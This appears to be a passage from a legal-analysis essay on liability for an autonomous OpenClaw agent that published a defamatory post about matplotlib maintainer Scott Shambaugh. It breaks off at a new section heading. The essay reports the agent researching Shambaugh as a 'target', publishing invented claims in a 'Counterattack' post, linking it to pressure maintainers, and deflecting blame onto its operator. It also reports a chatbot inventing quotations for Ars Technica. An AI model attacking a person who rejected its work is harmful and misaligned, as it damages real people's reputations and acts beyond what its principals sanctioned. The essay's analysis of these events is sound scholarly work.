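# Who answers when an autonomous AI agent publishes harmful content about a real person

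## The matplotlib case and the parties behind an agent's post

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools and accounts that let it carry out a long series of steps without a person approving each one. It can look up a named individual, write about them and publish the text online. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and accounts, and keeps it running. If an agent's post is false and harms the individual, somebody ought in principle to answer for it, as somebody would for a newspaper article. But several people and companies are behind the post, and perhaps none of them read it before it was published.

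In February 2026 an agent wrote such a post about a volunteer programmer named Scott Shambaugh, who knew of no earlier case like it.

### The attack and the apology

Shambaugh is a maintainer of matplotlib, the standard charting library for the Python programming language, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes enter an open-source project. Anyone else proposes a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or closes. Matplotlib's maintainers had been receiving a surge of poor AI-written proposals and had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must vouch for any new code.

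An account called crabby-rathbun, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. The small change swapped one array operation for a faster equivalent in three places, and the agent measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes closing the request as routine. In a second post, Shambaugh added that he had found the speed-up himself and written it up as an exercise for newcomers, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later judged the gain too fragile and machine-dependent to justify merging the change, whoever submitted it.

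The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It wrote that Shambaugh had closed the request because he had decided AI agents were not welcome. It claimed that the code had threatened him, that he had begun to doubt his own value, and that he wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". "It's insecurity, plain and simple," the agent wrote. It also accused him of prejudice and, after going through his past contributions, of hypocrisy, because the project had merged his 25% speed-up but rejected the agent's 36% one. According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider web for personal information about him, ignored context, and presented invented details as true.

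The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request, where matplotlib's developers would see it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the comment in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a blog entry named after Shambaugh's. After the link, the agent wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." By 12 February the agent had also published an apology, but it left the attack online and went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about that work.

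### What the operator admitted and denied

Nobody claimed the agent until about six days after the attack, when someone wrote anonymously as its operator. Shambaugh printed much of the account in the fourth post of his series. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had given MJ Rathbun the purpose of finding bugs in science-related projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. They had told it to create its own scheduled reminders for checking mentions, finding projects and responding to comments. They also told it to set up a website and blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages.

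The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported that its matplotlib comment had been badly received, the operator says they replied only "you should act more professional".

The operator denied instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reading the post before it went up. A third denial, as printed, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but is plainly missing a "not". The operator apologized only conditionally, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," as The Decoder quoted in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

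The operator denies having known about this particular post. Nobody outside can check that, though Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without instruction or approval at about 75%. The operator's admissions are more useful for deciding who is responsible, because they hold even if the denials are true. The operator admits building a system that published to the web under its own name, arranging not to read its output in advance, and telling it to stop asking.

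Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. Activity on the account then stopped.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is software that turns a language model into an agent. Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, and at two months old it had over 114,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, by Willison's count. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and took its present name on 30 January 2026, twelve days before the date on the attack.

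An operator first installs OpenClaw on a computer, where it runs continuously. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a study of OpenClaw and the sites around it, notes that all the data stays on that computer, with no central server between user and agent. So no central company keeps a log of what every OpenClaw agent does or can turn them all off. MJ Rathbun's operator used a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, to keep the agent from reaching their personal data.

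Next the operator connects a model. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agent designs, lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini among the choices, along with models that run on the operator's own hardware. The model produces only text. When that text contains a command, OpenClaw runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model stops issuing commands.

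A model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw stores what the agent needs to carry over in a folder of plain-text files. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating instructions, another for the agent's persona and tone, and others for its long-term memory and daily notes. The paper *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes much the same set for agents running in early 2026. These files go into the model's input along with the current task, and the agent can edit them as easily as the operator can.

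An OpenClaw agent runs on a timer, while a chatbot responds only when someone types. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Automation* page describes scheduled tasks, which run at exact times, and a "heartbeat", which by default gives the agent a turn about every 30 minutes to check its inbox or anything else on its checklist. Agents with this much freedom can do things nobody asked for. At Northeastern University, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* page introduces an agent called Mira that began by cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

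Finally, an agent needs accounts and a way to publish. MJ Rathbun had its own GitHub account and used GitHub's command-line tool, which lets a program do with typed commands what a person does by clicking. Its blog ran on GitHub Pages, which turns the files in a GitHub project into a public website. An agent set up this way can publish an article about someone with the same command it uses to save code.

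The agent listed its steps in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it wrote a "scathing" post, pushed it to GitHub Pages and linked to it from the closed pull request. It also listed two commands that retrieved Shambaugh's GitHub profile and his matplotlib history, below a note reading "Research the target". The first link it posted was broken, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. An agent's report of its reasons deserves little trust, since a language model can produce a plausible motive for anything, but the steps left public traces on GitHub, and none of them required a person to act.

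### The soul document

The persona file is named SOUL.md, and OpenClaw users call it the soul document. The operator published MJ Rathbun's. It opens with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and its "core truths" include "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

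Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It is a page of plain English that describes a cocky, blunt programmer and includes an instruction not to be cruel. It contains none of the elaborate role-play or strings of odd characters that people usually need to get round a model's training and make it misbehave.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a ready-made prompt for operators who find their agent bland. Six of the prompt's eight instructions appear almost word for word in MJ Rathbun's file, including those about strong opinions, swearing and calling things out. If the prompt was already in circulation in early 2026, OpenClaw's developers wrote a good part of the agent's personality. The guide does include a warning that an agent's tone should suit the setting when it replies in public. The lines that look most relevant to the attack, about not standing down,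 free speech and being a god, are not in the guide.

The starter version in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, as of November 2026, includes the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", and the July version also had a caution about external actions. MJ Rathbun's file has neither. If the February template contained a similar line, somebody took it out.

The operator may not have written all the instructions in MJ Rathbun's file. Both that file and the template end by telling the agent, "This file is yours to evolve." The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added and altered others. This complicates any rule that holds people responsible for the instructions they gave, because these instructions may have no single author.

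### Who controlled what

The operator had the most control of anyone involved. They chose the task, the models, the schedule and the accounts. They could also have required the agent to submit posts for approval, and could switch it off at any time. Only the operator could do all of this, and no one else knew their identity.

Steinberger, who wrote the OpenClaw framework, and its contributors controlled the defaults for what the starter files contain, how often the agent wakes, and whether it may rewrite its own persona. Those defaults shape many agents at once. But Steinberger and the contributors did not control any individual agent after release, because OpenClaw is free software and, as Shambaugh pointed out, hundreds of thousands of personal computers already had copies.

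The model provider is the company that trains a model or serves it to operators. Training largely determines which requests a model will refuse, and Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would decline to write such a piece for someone who asked on their websites. A provider that serves the model from its own computers also receives every request and can cut a customer off. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single company saw all of the agent's requests. Tracing the attack to one model would require the operator's records or a search through each provider's logs. If an operator runs a downloaded model at home, the company that made it doesn't see any of the requests.

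GitHub was the host of both the blog and the comment thread that advertised it, and had no part in writing either. It could take the post down or suspend the account, and it presumably held whatever details the operator gave when signing up.

The last group is the people and programs that repeat a story. They matter because a post on an unknown blog reaches few readers by itself. In this case, the most prominent of them added its own falsehoods.

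### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On Friday 13 February, Condé Nast's technology publication Ars Technica ran an article about the attack. It attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including a warning that agents "can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Nobody from Ars Technica had spoken to him. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot unable to open the page had made up the quotations.

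Ars Technica pulled the article the same day. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports what followed. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, publicly took responsibility, saying he had been ill and rushing and had used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of the real text. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, published a note calling what happened "a serious failure of our standards". He wrote that the publication had reviewed its recent work, had found no other cases, and had apologised to Shambaugh.

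In his third post, Shambaugh complained that Ars Technica's brief retraction had led some readers to think the underlying story was false. He asked the publication to restore the full text and state exactly what was wrong with it. Even so, he called the affair an example of the system working. Readers knew whom to be angry with and left more than 1,300 comments under the editor's note, and the publication wanted to regain its reputation.

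If the operator's account is true, an AI system made up the damaging material in both episodes and no human checked it. But Ars Technica had a masthead, a byline, a written policy on AI and an editor with the authority to retract, while MJ Rathbun had a pseudonym and an operator who came forward six days later without giving a name.

### What a defamation claim requires

Shambaugh calls the agent's post defamatory. Defamation is the civil wrong of communicating a false statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation, and in the United States someone who sues for it generally has to establish each of the following:

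- the statement is one of fact, something a court could check, and not an opinion
- it is false
- the defendant published it, which in this area of law means only that they communicated it to at least one person other than its subject
- readers would understand it to be about the person suing
- the defendant was at fault
- it did harm, though for some especially serious accusations courts presume the harm

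Publication and identification are easy to establish because the post was on the open web with Shambaugh's name in the title. Harm is arguable. Shambaugh reported that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and not to his account. He also worried about how an employer's AI system would interpret the post if he applied for a job in the future.

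Fact and falsity are harder to prove. The claim that Shambaugh acted from insecurity is a guess about his motives, and American courts usually treat such guesses as opinion when the writer sets out the facts behind them. The central factual allegation, that he closed the request because an AI had submitted it, is close to true, since he had written that the issue was for human contributors. A lawsuit would have to rest on the details that Shambaugh says the agent invented, and on whether they made him look worse than the accurate parts did. A defamation case over the post would probably be weaker than the post's fame suggests. It would be much stronger if the agent had accused him of faking benchmark results.

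Ars Technica's quotations, by contrast, were certainly false and certainly about him, but the remarks attributed to him were sensible, and few readers would hold them against him. A false statement that does not harm its subject's reputation is not defamatory.

The fault standard depends on who is suing. A private individual usually has to show negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The US Supreme Court allowed states to adopt that standard in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Public officials and public figures have to show actual malice, a standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Shambaugh looks like a private individual, though a defendant could argue that a maintainer of such widely used software is a public figure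 in disputes about that software.

Whether the standard is negligence or actual malice matters much more with an agent than with a human writer. Negligence can include conduct well before the post, such as letting an agent publish about people without anyone reading its work. Actual malice depends on what someone believed about the statement itself, and an operator who never saw the statement had no beliefs about it.

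Other countries divide the work differently. In England, for instance, it is the defendant who has to prove that a statement was true.

A person targeted by an agent may also have a harassment or privacy claim. Harassment law covers conduct that targets a person and usually requires a pattern, so one post might not be enough where a week of posts would be. Privacy law, unlike defamation law, can cover the publication of intimate facts even when they are true. MJ Rathbun seems to have used only material that was already public, but a similar agent with access to someone's leaked messages would immediately raise privacy concerns.

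### Four answers

All of these claims need a defendant, and there are four candidate answers to the question of who is responsible.

One party is the operator. Shambaugh writes in his first post that, in theory, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. The operator started the agent and could have stopped it, and on this view is responsible even without having chosen its words.

Another party that might be held responsible is the AI company. Its model generated the words, and the company decided through training what the model would write. The company is also far easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist, and better able to pay damages.

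GitHub, as the host, is arguably answerable too. It kept the post available and could remove it without knowing who the operator was, though it neither wrote the post nor asked for it.

The remaining answer is that nobody can be held accountable under current rules. The operator can say they never saw the post, the company can say it never asked for one, and the host can say the words were someone else's. The agent is not a person and cannot be sued. *No One to Blame* (2026) offers 20 diagnostic questions for finding where accountability for an AI system breaks down. The paper uses OpenClaw as its worked example and Shambaugh's account as one of its three sources.

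## The view that the operator is the speaker

The case for holding the operator responsible begins with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them. It classes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Even if the program malfunctions in a way its user never anticipated, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose crane or printing press malfunctions.

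If an agent is an instrument, the post about Shambaugh came from the operator, much as a leaflet comes from whoever runs the press. The operator chose the job and supplied the publishing access, and only the operator could have stopped the agent beforehand. The operator didn't choose the words, but people who start a machine often don't choose exactly what it does.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, supply a theory for this view. The two Yale law professors point out that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Someone who replaced an employee with a program might therefore escape liability because nobody intended the harm. They want courts to apply objective standards and ask whether the people who designed, deployed and used the program took reasonable care. They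 add that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, a sensible test that American defamation law only partly meets.

### Publishing by carelessness

Defamation law defines publication broadly, which makes it harder for an operator to argue that the agent published the post and they did not. Under section 577 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person can publish a statement intentionally or by a negligent act. vLex's *7.2.3 Publication* gives the same rule for Arizona. The official commentary on section 577 treats an act as negligent if a reasonable person would have recognised an unreasonable risk that the defamatory material would reach somebody else.

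A typical case is a person who writes an insulting letter and carelessly leaves it where visitors will read it. That person knows what the letter contains, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the public to see the blog but was careless about what would be on it. A court could find that the operator intentionally published the whole blog, as a newspaper owner publishes pages they haven't read, or that letting an unsupervised program write about people was negligent. Either finding would probably satisfy this element. The rule may change, since the American Law Institute is revising its defamation sections in *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, partly to deal with the internet.

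Under a further rule in Section 577, someone who knows of defamatory material on property they control, and who intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it, is liable for its continued publication. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court held that a jury could find tavern owners liable for a remark about a woman written on the men's-room wall, because the bartender had heard about it and was slow to remove it.

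MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the blog and could have deleted the post at any time in the six days before they came forward. They had asked for a blog so that they could read what the agent was doing, and on 11 February the blog also carried the agent's log of the attack. Its "Next Steps" were to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and to document future incidents. An operator who looked at the blog that week would have known about the post. The main obstacle to holding the operator responsible for leaving it up is that American courts generally treat a web page as published once, on the day it goes up, and they might not extend a rule about tavern walls to a blog.

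### Employers, supervisors and keepers of animals

Employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* calls this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"). If the rule applied to MJ Rathbun, the agent's operator would be liable almost automatically, because the operator had told the agent to blog about its work and document its engagement on GitHub.

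The rule doesn't apply, because legal agency is a relationship between persons. Desai (2026) quotes the Restatement's definition, in which one person, the "principal", agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A program is not a person, so it cannot be an employee or commit a wrong for which someone else is liable.

Under this view, the operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted outside its assigned work, as employers sometimes can with their employees. But the injured person has to prove that the operator was personally at fault.

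The second drawback can be serious. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter had knowingly invented details in a feature about a family whose father had died in a bridge collapse. Nobody showed that the newspaper's owner knew about the inventions, but the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner because the reporter had written the story as part of his job. *Cantrell* was a privacy case, but the fault standard was actual malice, which public figures must also prove in defamation cases. If the newspaper had used an agent in place of the reporter, there would have been no employee whose dishonesty the court could attribute to the owner. The owner would have received the reduction in responsibility that Ayres and Balkin say the law should refuse.

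One way to close the gap is to treat the agent's conduct as intentional. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when courts should do that for a particular legal purpose. They would then attribute the conduct to people without making the AI a legal person. MJ Rathbun's log, with its "Counterattack" heading, would be good evidence of an intention to attack but much weaker evidence of actual malice, which concerns falsity rather than hostility.

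A claim for negligent supervision avoids the problem of personhood, because it concerns the operator's own carelessness. Ayres and Balkin treat this as a separate route to liability, in which a person may be liable for employing a badly trained or badly regulated program, just as they may be for failing to supervise a human. The operator's account supports such a claim. The operator used a virtual machine to protect their own data, which shows that they had thought about what the agent might do wrong. They describe no similar precaution to protect anyone else, and when the agent reported comments to them, they told it to stop asking.

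Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and the other usual remedies for unreliable agents may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious objection to expecting an operator to watch thousands of actions as they happen, but a weaker objection to requiring an operator to approve blog posts. The post criticising a maintainer was not urgent, and the agent could have waited a day for someone to read it.

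A plaintiff cannot avoid the limits on defamation claims by calling the claim negligent supervision. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a publication for emotional distress instead. An injured person who sues over a careless operator's publication should likewise expect to have to prove that it was false and that the operator had the level of fault that defamation law requires.

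People also often compare agents to animals. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's fourth post compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. The law on animal keepers fits agents in some ways, since an animal acts unpredictably and has no legal responsibilities, and its keeper pays for the damage. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. The keeper of a dog is liable in the same way only if they knew that that particular dog was dangerous.

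This strict form of liability is unavailable for defamation in the United States. *Gertz*, which let states adopt the negligence standard, also barred them from imposing liability without fault. But an operator's knowledge of an earlier attack can still matter, as a dog owner's knowledge of an earlier bite does. An operator whose agent has attacked one person, and who leaves it running with the same instructions and accounts, will find it very hard to claim that a second attack was a surprise. Shambaugh reports no second attack by MJ Rathbun, though its operator left it running.

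### Fault towards a private individual

Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI at 5%. In either case, someone knew what the post contained, and a court could assess that person's fault in the ordinary way. Fault is harder to assess in the more likely case, where no human had read the post before it was published.

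If Shambaugh is a private individual, he would usually have to prove negligence. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 3.11B*, a model jury instruction, cites section 580B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a publisher is at fault if they negligently failed to find out whether the statement was false. An operator who arranges not to read posts has not found out whether they are false, so negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have done so.

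Ayres and Balkin take this view, at least for the models of 2024. They say people who use language models should know that the models make things up, and should take reasonable steps to check the output before spreading it. They allow that models may one day be reliable enough for users to trust. Lawyers at Haynes Boone, an American firm, give the example of a newspaper reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and prints false allegations without checking them. They advise vetting a chatbot's output like information from any other source. The reporter had read the allegations before printing them, but the operator of an autonomous agent may not see what it publishes beforehand.

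The precaution would also have taken only about five minutes for a 1,100-word post, and the operator could have limited it to posts that named a person. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the plaintiff lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what the company had done carelessly. MJ Rathbun's operator has published much of that kind of evidence about their own conduct.

The operator's best defence is that the attack was unforeseeable. They had set up a coding agent, its persona file included an instruction not to be an asshole, and Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier attack of this kind. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article about personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that defendants should not escape liability just because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. That argument is hardly necessary in MJ Rathbun's case, because the operator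 had asked for a blog about the agent's dealings on GitHub, and those dealings were with named people who could reject its contributions. An unfair remark about one of them was foreseeable, even if a long personal attack was not. Such attacks are easier to foresee now that operators can read about what happened to Shambaugh.

A private individual would therefore have a reasonable chance of proving fault, but might not win much money. Under *Gertz*, when the subject is of public concern, a plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but cannot get punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without proof. Actual injury includes humiliation and distress as well as lost income. Shambaugh spent hours writing a rebuttal on the day he found the post, and he thinks it has worked so far. If he is right, his damages would be lower.

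### Fault towards a public figure

A public figure has a much harder time. The US Supreme Court explained in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness means the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement it had printed, but this was not enough because nobody had shown that the staff responsible for the advertisement knew it was false. A publisher can therefore be safer if it never checks a statement than if it checks and starts to doubt it.

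Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as recklessness. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper relied on a doubtful source to accuse a candidate for judge of misconduct. It had not interviewed the witness best placed to confirm or deny the story, or listened to a tape that might have settled part of it. The Supreme Court held that merely failing to investigate does not amount to actual malice, but that purposefully avoiding the truth can.

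"You respond, dont ask me" looks like purposeful avoidance, but the journalists in *Harte-Hanks* avoided evidence about a particular story, which they had read and had reason to doubt, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator avoided all the agent's work, most of it harmless code. It is hard to have serious doubts about a statement you don't know exists. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court that someone who publishes whatever a machine produces, knowing that it makes things up, is reckless about every statement published. That argument would stretch the present rule a long way and would probably fail for a coding agent's first offence. It would have a better chance if the operator knew that the agent had already invented claims about people and still let it publish unread.

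Courts generally judge actual malice as of the time of publication, so learning about the post afterwards may make little difference. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's refusal to retract was not enough to prove actual malice. The plaintiff would do better to argue that leaving the post up was a new publication, under the rule about the tavern wall.

Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice where a person designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. The soul document falls far short of that. Ayres and Balkin also propose a broader rule: where the law would require a human to have known something or been reckless, they would ask only whether the people behind an AI program behaved reasonably. They reason that courts require proof of a guilty state of mind so that fear doesn't keep people from speaking, and that a program has no such fear. They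 draw on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court gave the risk of deterring speech as its reason for protecting people who face prosecution over online threats.

But the defendant would still be a person. A local newspaper with an agent that summarises council votes might switch it off if any careless mistake about a councillor could lead to a lawsuit, and its readers would lose something useful. The newspaper would, however, give up only machine output that its editors had not read. They could still criticise councillors as freely as before, and the actual malice rule exists mainly to protect that kind of speech. Ayres and Balkin have the stronger argument, but state legislatures cannot adopt their rule where *Sullivan* applies, because actual malice is a constitutional requirement. The Supreme Court would have to make an exception for unread AI text.

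The operator might argue that the affair made Shambaugh a public figure, but that argument should fail. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a senator had mocked a scientist's federally funded research and then argued that the resulting attention made the scientist a public figure. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot create their own defence in this way.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

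California has removed one defence by statute, AB 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.law, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An agent's operator uses AI, so the section would cover MJ Rathbun's operator if California law governed the case. Nobody has publicly established where the operator lives.

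The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the defence. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

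TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as barring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

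Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. In California, MJ Rathbun's operator could not argue that they aren't liable because the agent acted by itself. They could argue that they never read the post and so didn't know it was false, because that denies something the plaintiff has to prove. They could also argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. AB 316 is therefore of some use to a private individual suing for negligence but of very little use to a public figure. No court appears to have applied it in a reported decision.

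### English law, where ignorance is less of an excuse

In England, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), a defamation claimant has to show that the statement referred to them, that someone communicated it to a third party, and that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. They don't have to show that anyone intended to defame them. The classic case is *Hulton v Jones* (1910), about a newspaper sketch that mocked a churchwarden called Artemus Jones. The newspaper said it had invented him. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister, sued and won because readers had reasonably taken the sketch to be about him.

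An operator who hasn't read the post may also lose defences that a human author would have. English law protects honest opinion, but the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. It also protects publication on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. An operator who didn't know about the post had no opinion of Shambaugh and no belief about whether publishing it was in the public interest. Not knowing about the post would therefore leave an operator worse off under English law, although it would protect an American operator sued by a public figure.

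The fullest guidance on how English law applies to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce works to clarify the law on new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it. It published the final statement on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

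The taskforce took much the same position on employers as the American Restatement, that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does because an AI is not a legal person. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the taskforce also believes several common defences to defamation will be unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's draft distinguished between primary publishers, who create defamatory material, and secondary publishers, who pass on what others created. Under the final statement, whether a person counts as a publisher depends instead on whether they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to meet that test if they review the AI's output before publication or deliberately deploy the AI to publish statements to the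 public in the course of business.

MJ Rathbun's operator did not review the post and describes running a personal experiment, not a business, so neither of the taskforce's two indications fits them well. But an operator who tells an agent to blog frequently has surely authorised it to blog, and the dispute would be over whether that covers a post they would not have approved. Slaughter and May, in *New statement on liability for AI harms*, regards automated journalism as the straightforward case and expects the publisher to be harder to identify in others. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, likewise calls identifying the publisher one of the most difficult questions in this area.

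A statutory defence from 1996 protects people who were not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to suspect that they were helping to publish something defamatory. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the taskforce found it unclear how this defence applies to AI-generated text. The operator could argue that they were not the author, although no other human was. They would still have to show reasonable care, which would be difficult because, by their own account, their replies were five to ten words long.

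### Four sentences from the post

No court appears to have ruled on MJ Rathbun's post, and Shambaugh's accounts of the affair mention no lawsuit, so any account of how an American court would treat it is a prediction. Publication and identification are easy to establish. Fault depends on the operator's conduct and would be much the same for every sentence in the post. The sentences differ in whether they make factual claims, whether those claims are false, and whether they would damage a reputation.

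In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a statement can be defamatory, even when presented as an opinion, if it implies a false fact that someone could prove or disprove. The Court added that a writer who states the facts behind an opinion may still be liable if those facts are wrong or incomplete.

The statement that Shambaugh "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" is one of fact, which a court could check against what he wrote and the project's rules. It is inaccurate because the maintainers adopted the policy as a group, and the policy allowed AI-written code that a human vouched for. But a legal claim over it would fail. Courts ignore inaccuracies that leave the gist of a statement true, and Shambaugh did close the request because it came from an agent. Few people would think badly of a maintainer for enforcing his project's rules, either.

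The agent wrote that Shambaugh "hid comments from other bots on the issue," a factual claim about something GitHub lets maintainers do. If the claim were false, Shambaugh could probably prove that from the page's history. But it would hardly matter, because hiding automated comments is routine and the accusation does little harm.

The agent presented an invented quotation as Shambaugh's private thought: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" Shambaugh never said this, and invented quotations can be defamatory, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). However, the agent introduced the passage with "Here's what I think actually happened", and readers know that a blogger can't know someone's private thoughts, so a court would most likely treat the quotation as a guess. If the agent had claimed to be quoting an email from Shambaugh, the quotation would have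 been a false statement of fact that could be checked.

**The accusation of hypocrisy.** In its log, the agent summarised this as "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". Hypocrisy is a judgment, and nobody has disputed the two percentages. Shambaugh could argue that the agent left out relevant facts, since no human had vouched for its request and the request concerned an exercise he had set aside for newcomers. A reader who knew that would see no double standard. This is probably the best of the four for a plaintiff. It is still weak, because the agent made clear that it was complaining about being treated differently from a human, so readers could judge for themselves whether that was hypocritical.

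Courts are most likely to protect the harshest sentences. If the accusation is checkable and damaging, such as a claim that someone faked benchmark results, the case would depend on whether the operator was at fault, and a private individual who sued would have a good argument on that point.

### The agent's argument for its operator

The agent objected to blaming the operator. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes in his third post, it wrote that it had been told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the matplotlib incident. It claimed that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

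This gets the comparison backwards. Only the boss who preaches restraint beforehand has taken any care to prevent the harm, and in a negligence case a court looks at what the defendant did before the damage. A later correction may prevent further harm. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using it to prove earlier negligence, so that people are not punished for fixing things, but the rules don't make it a defence. The comparison with employment would also hurt the operator, since an employer can be liable for what an employee did as part of the job even if the employer had forbidden it.

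The agent also argued, wrongly, that an operator can do little more than add a note to the prompt, whereas a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate. An operator has more power over an agent than an employer has over an employee, because they can rewrite its instructions, withdraw its GitHub access or switch it off without notice. MJ Rathbun's operator says they sent it a five-word reprimand instead.

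The agent added, "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." This comment is a reason to hold the operator responsible, at least for the parameters the operator set. Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on it, because the agent also said that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance. If that is true, the later correction did not come from a boss.

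## The view that the AI company is the speaker

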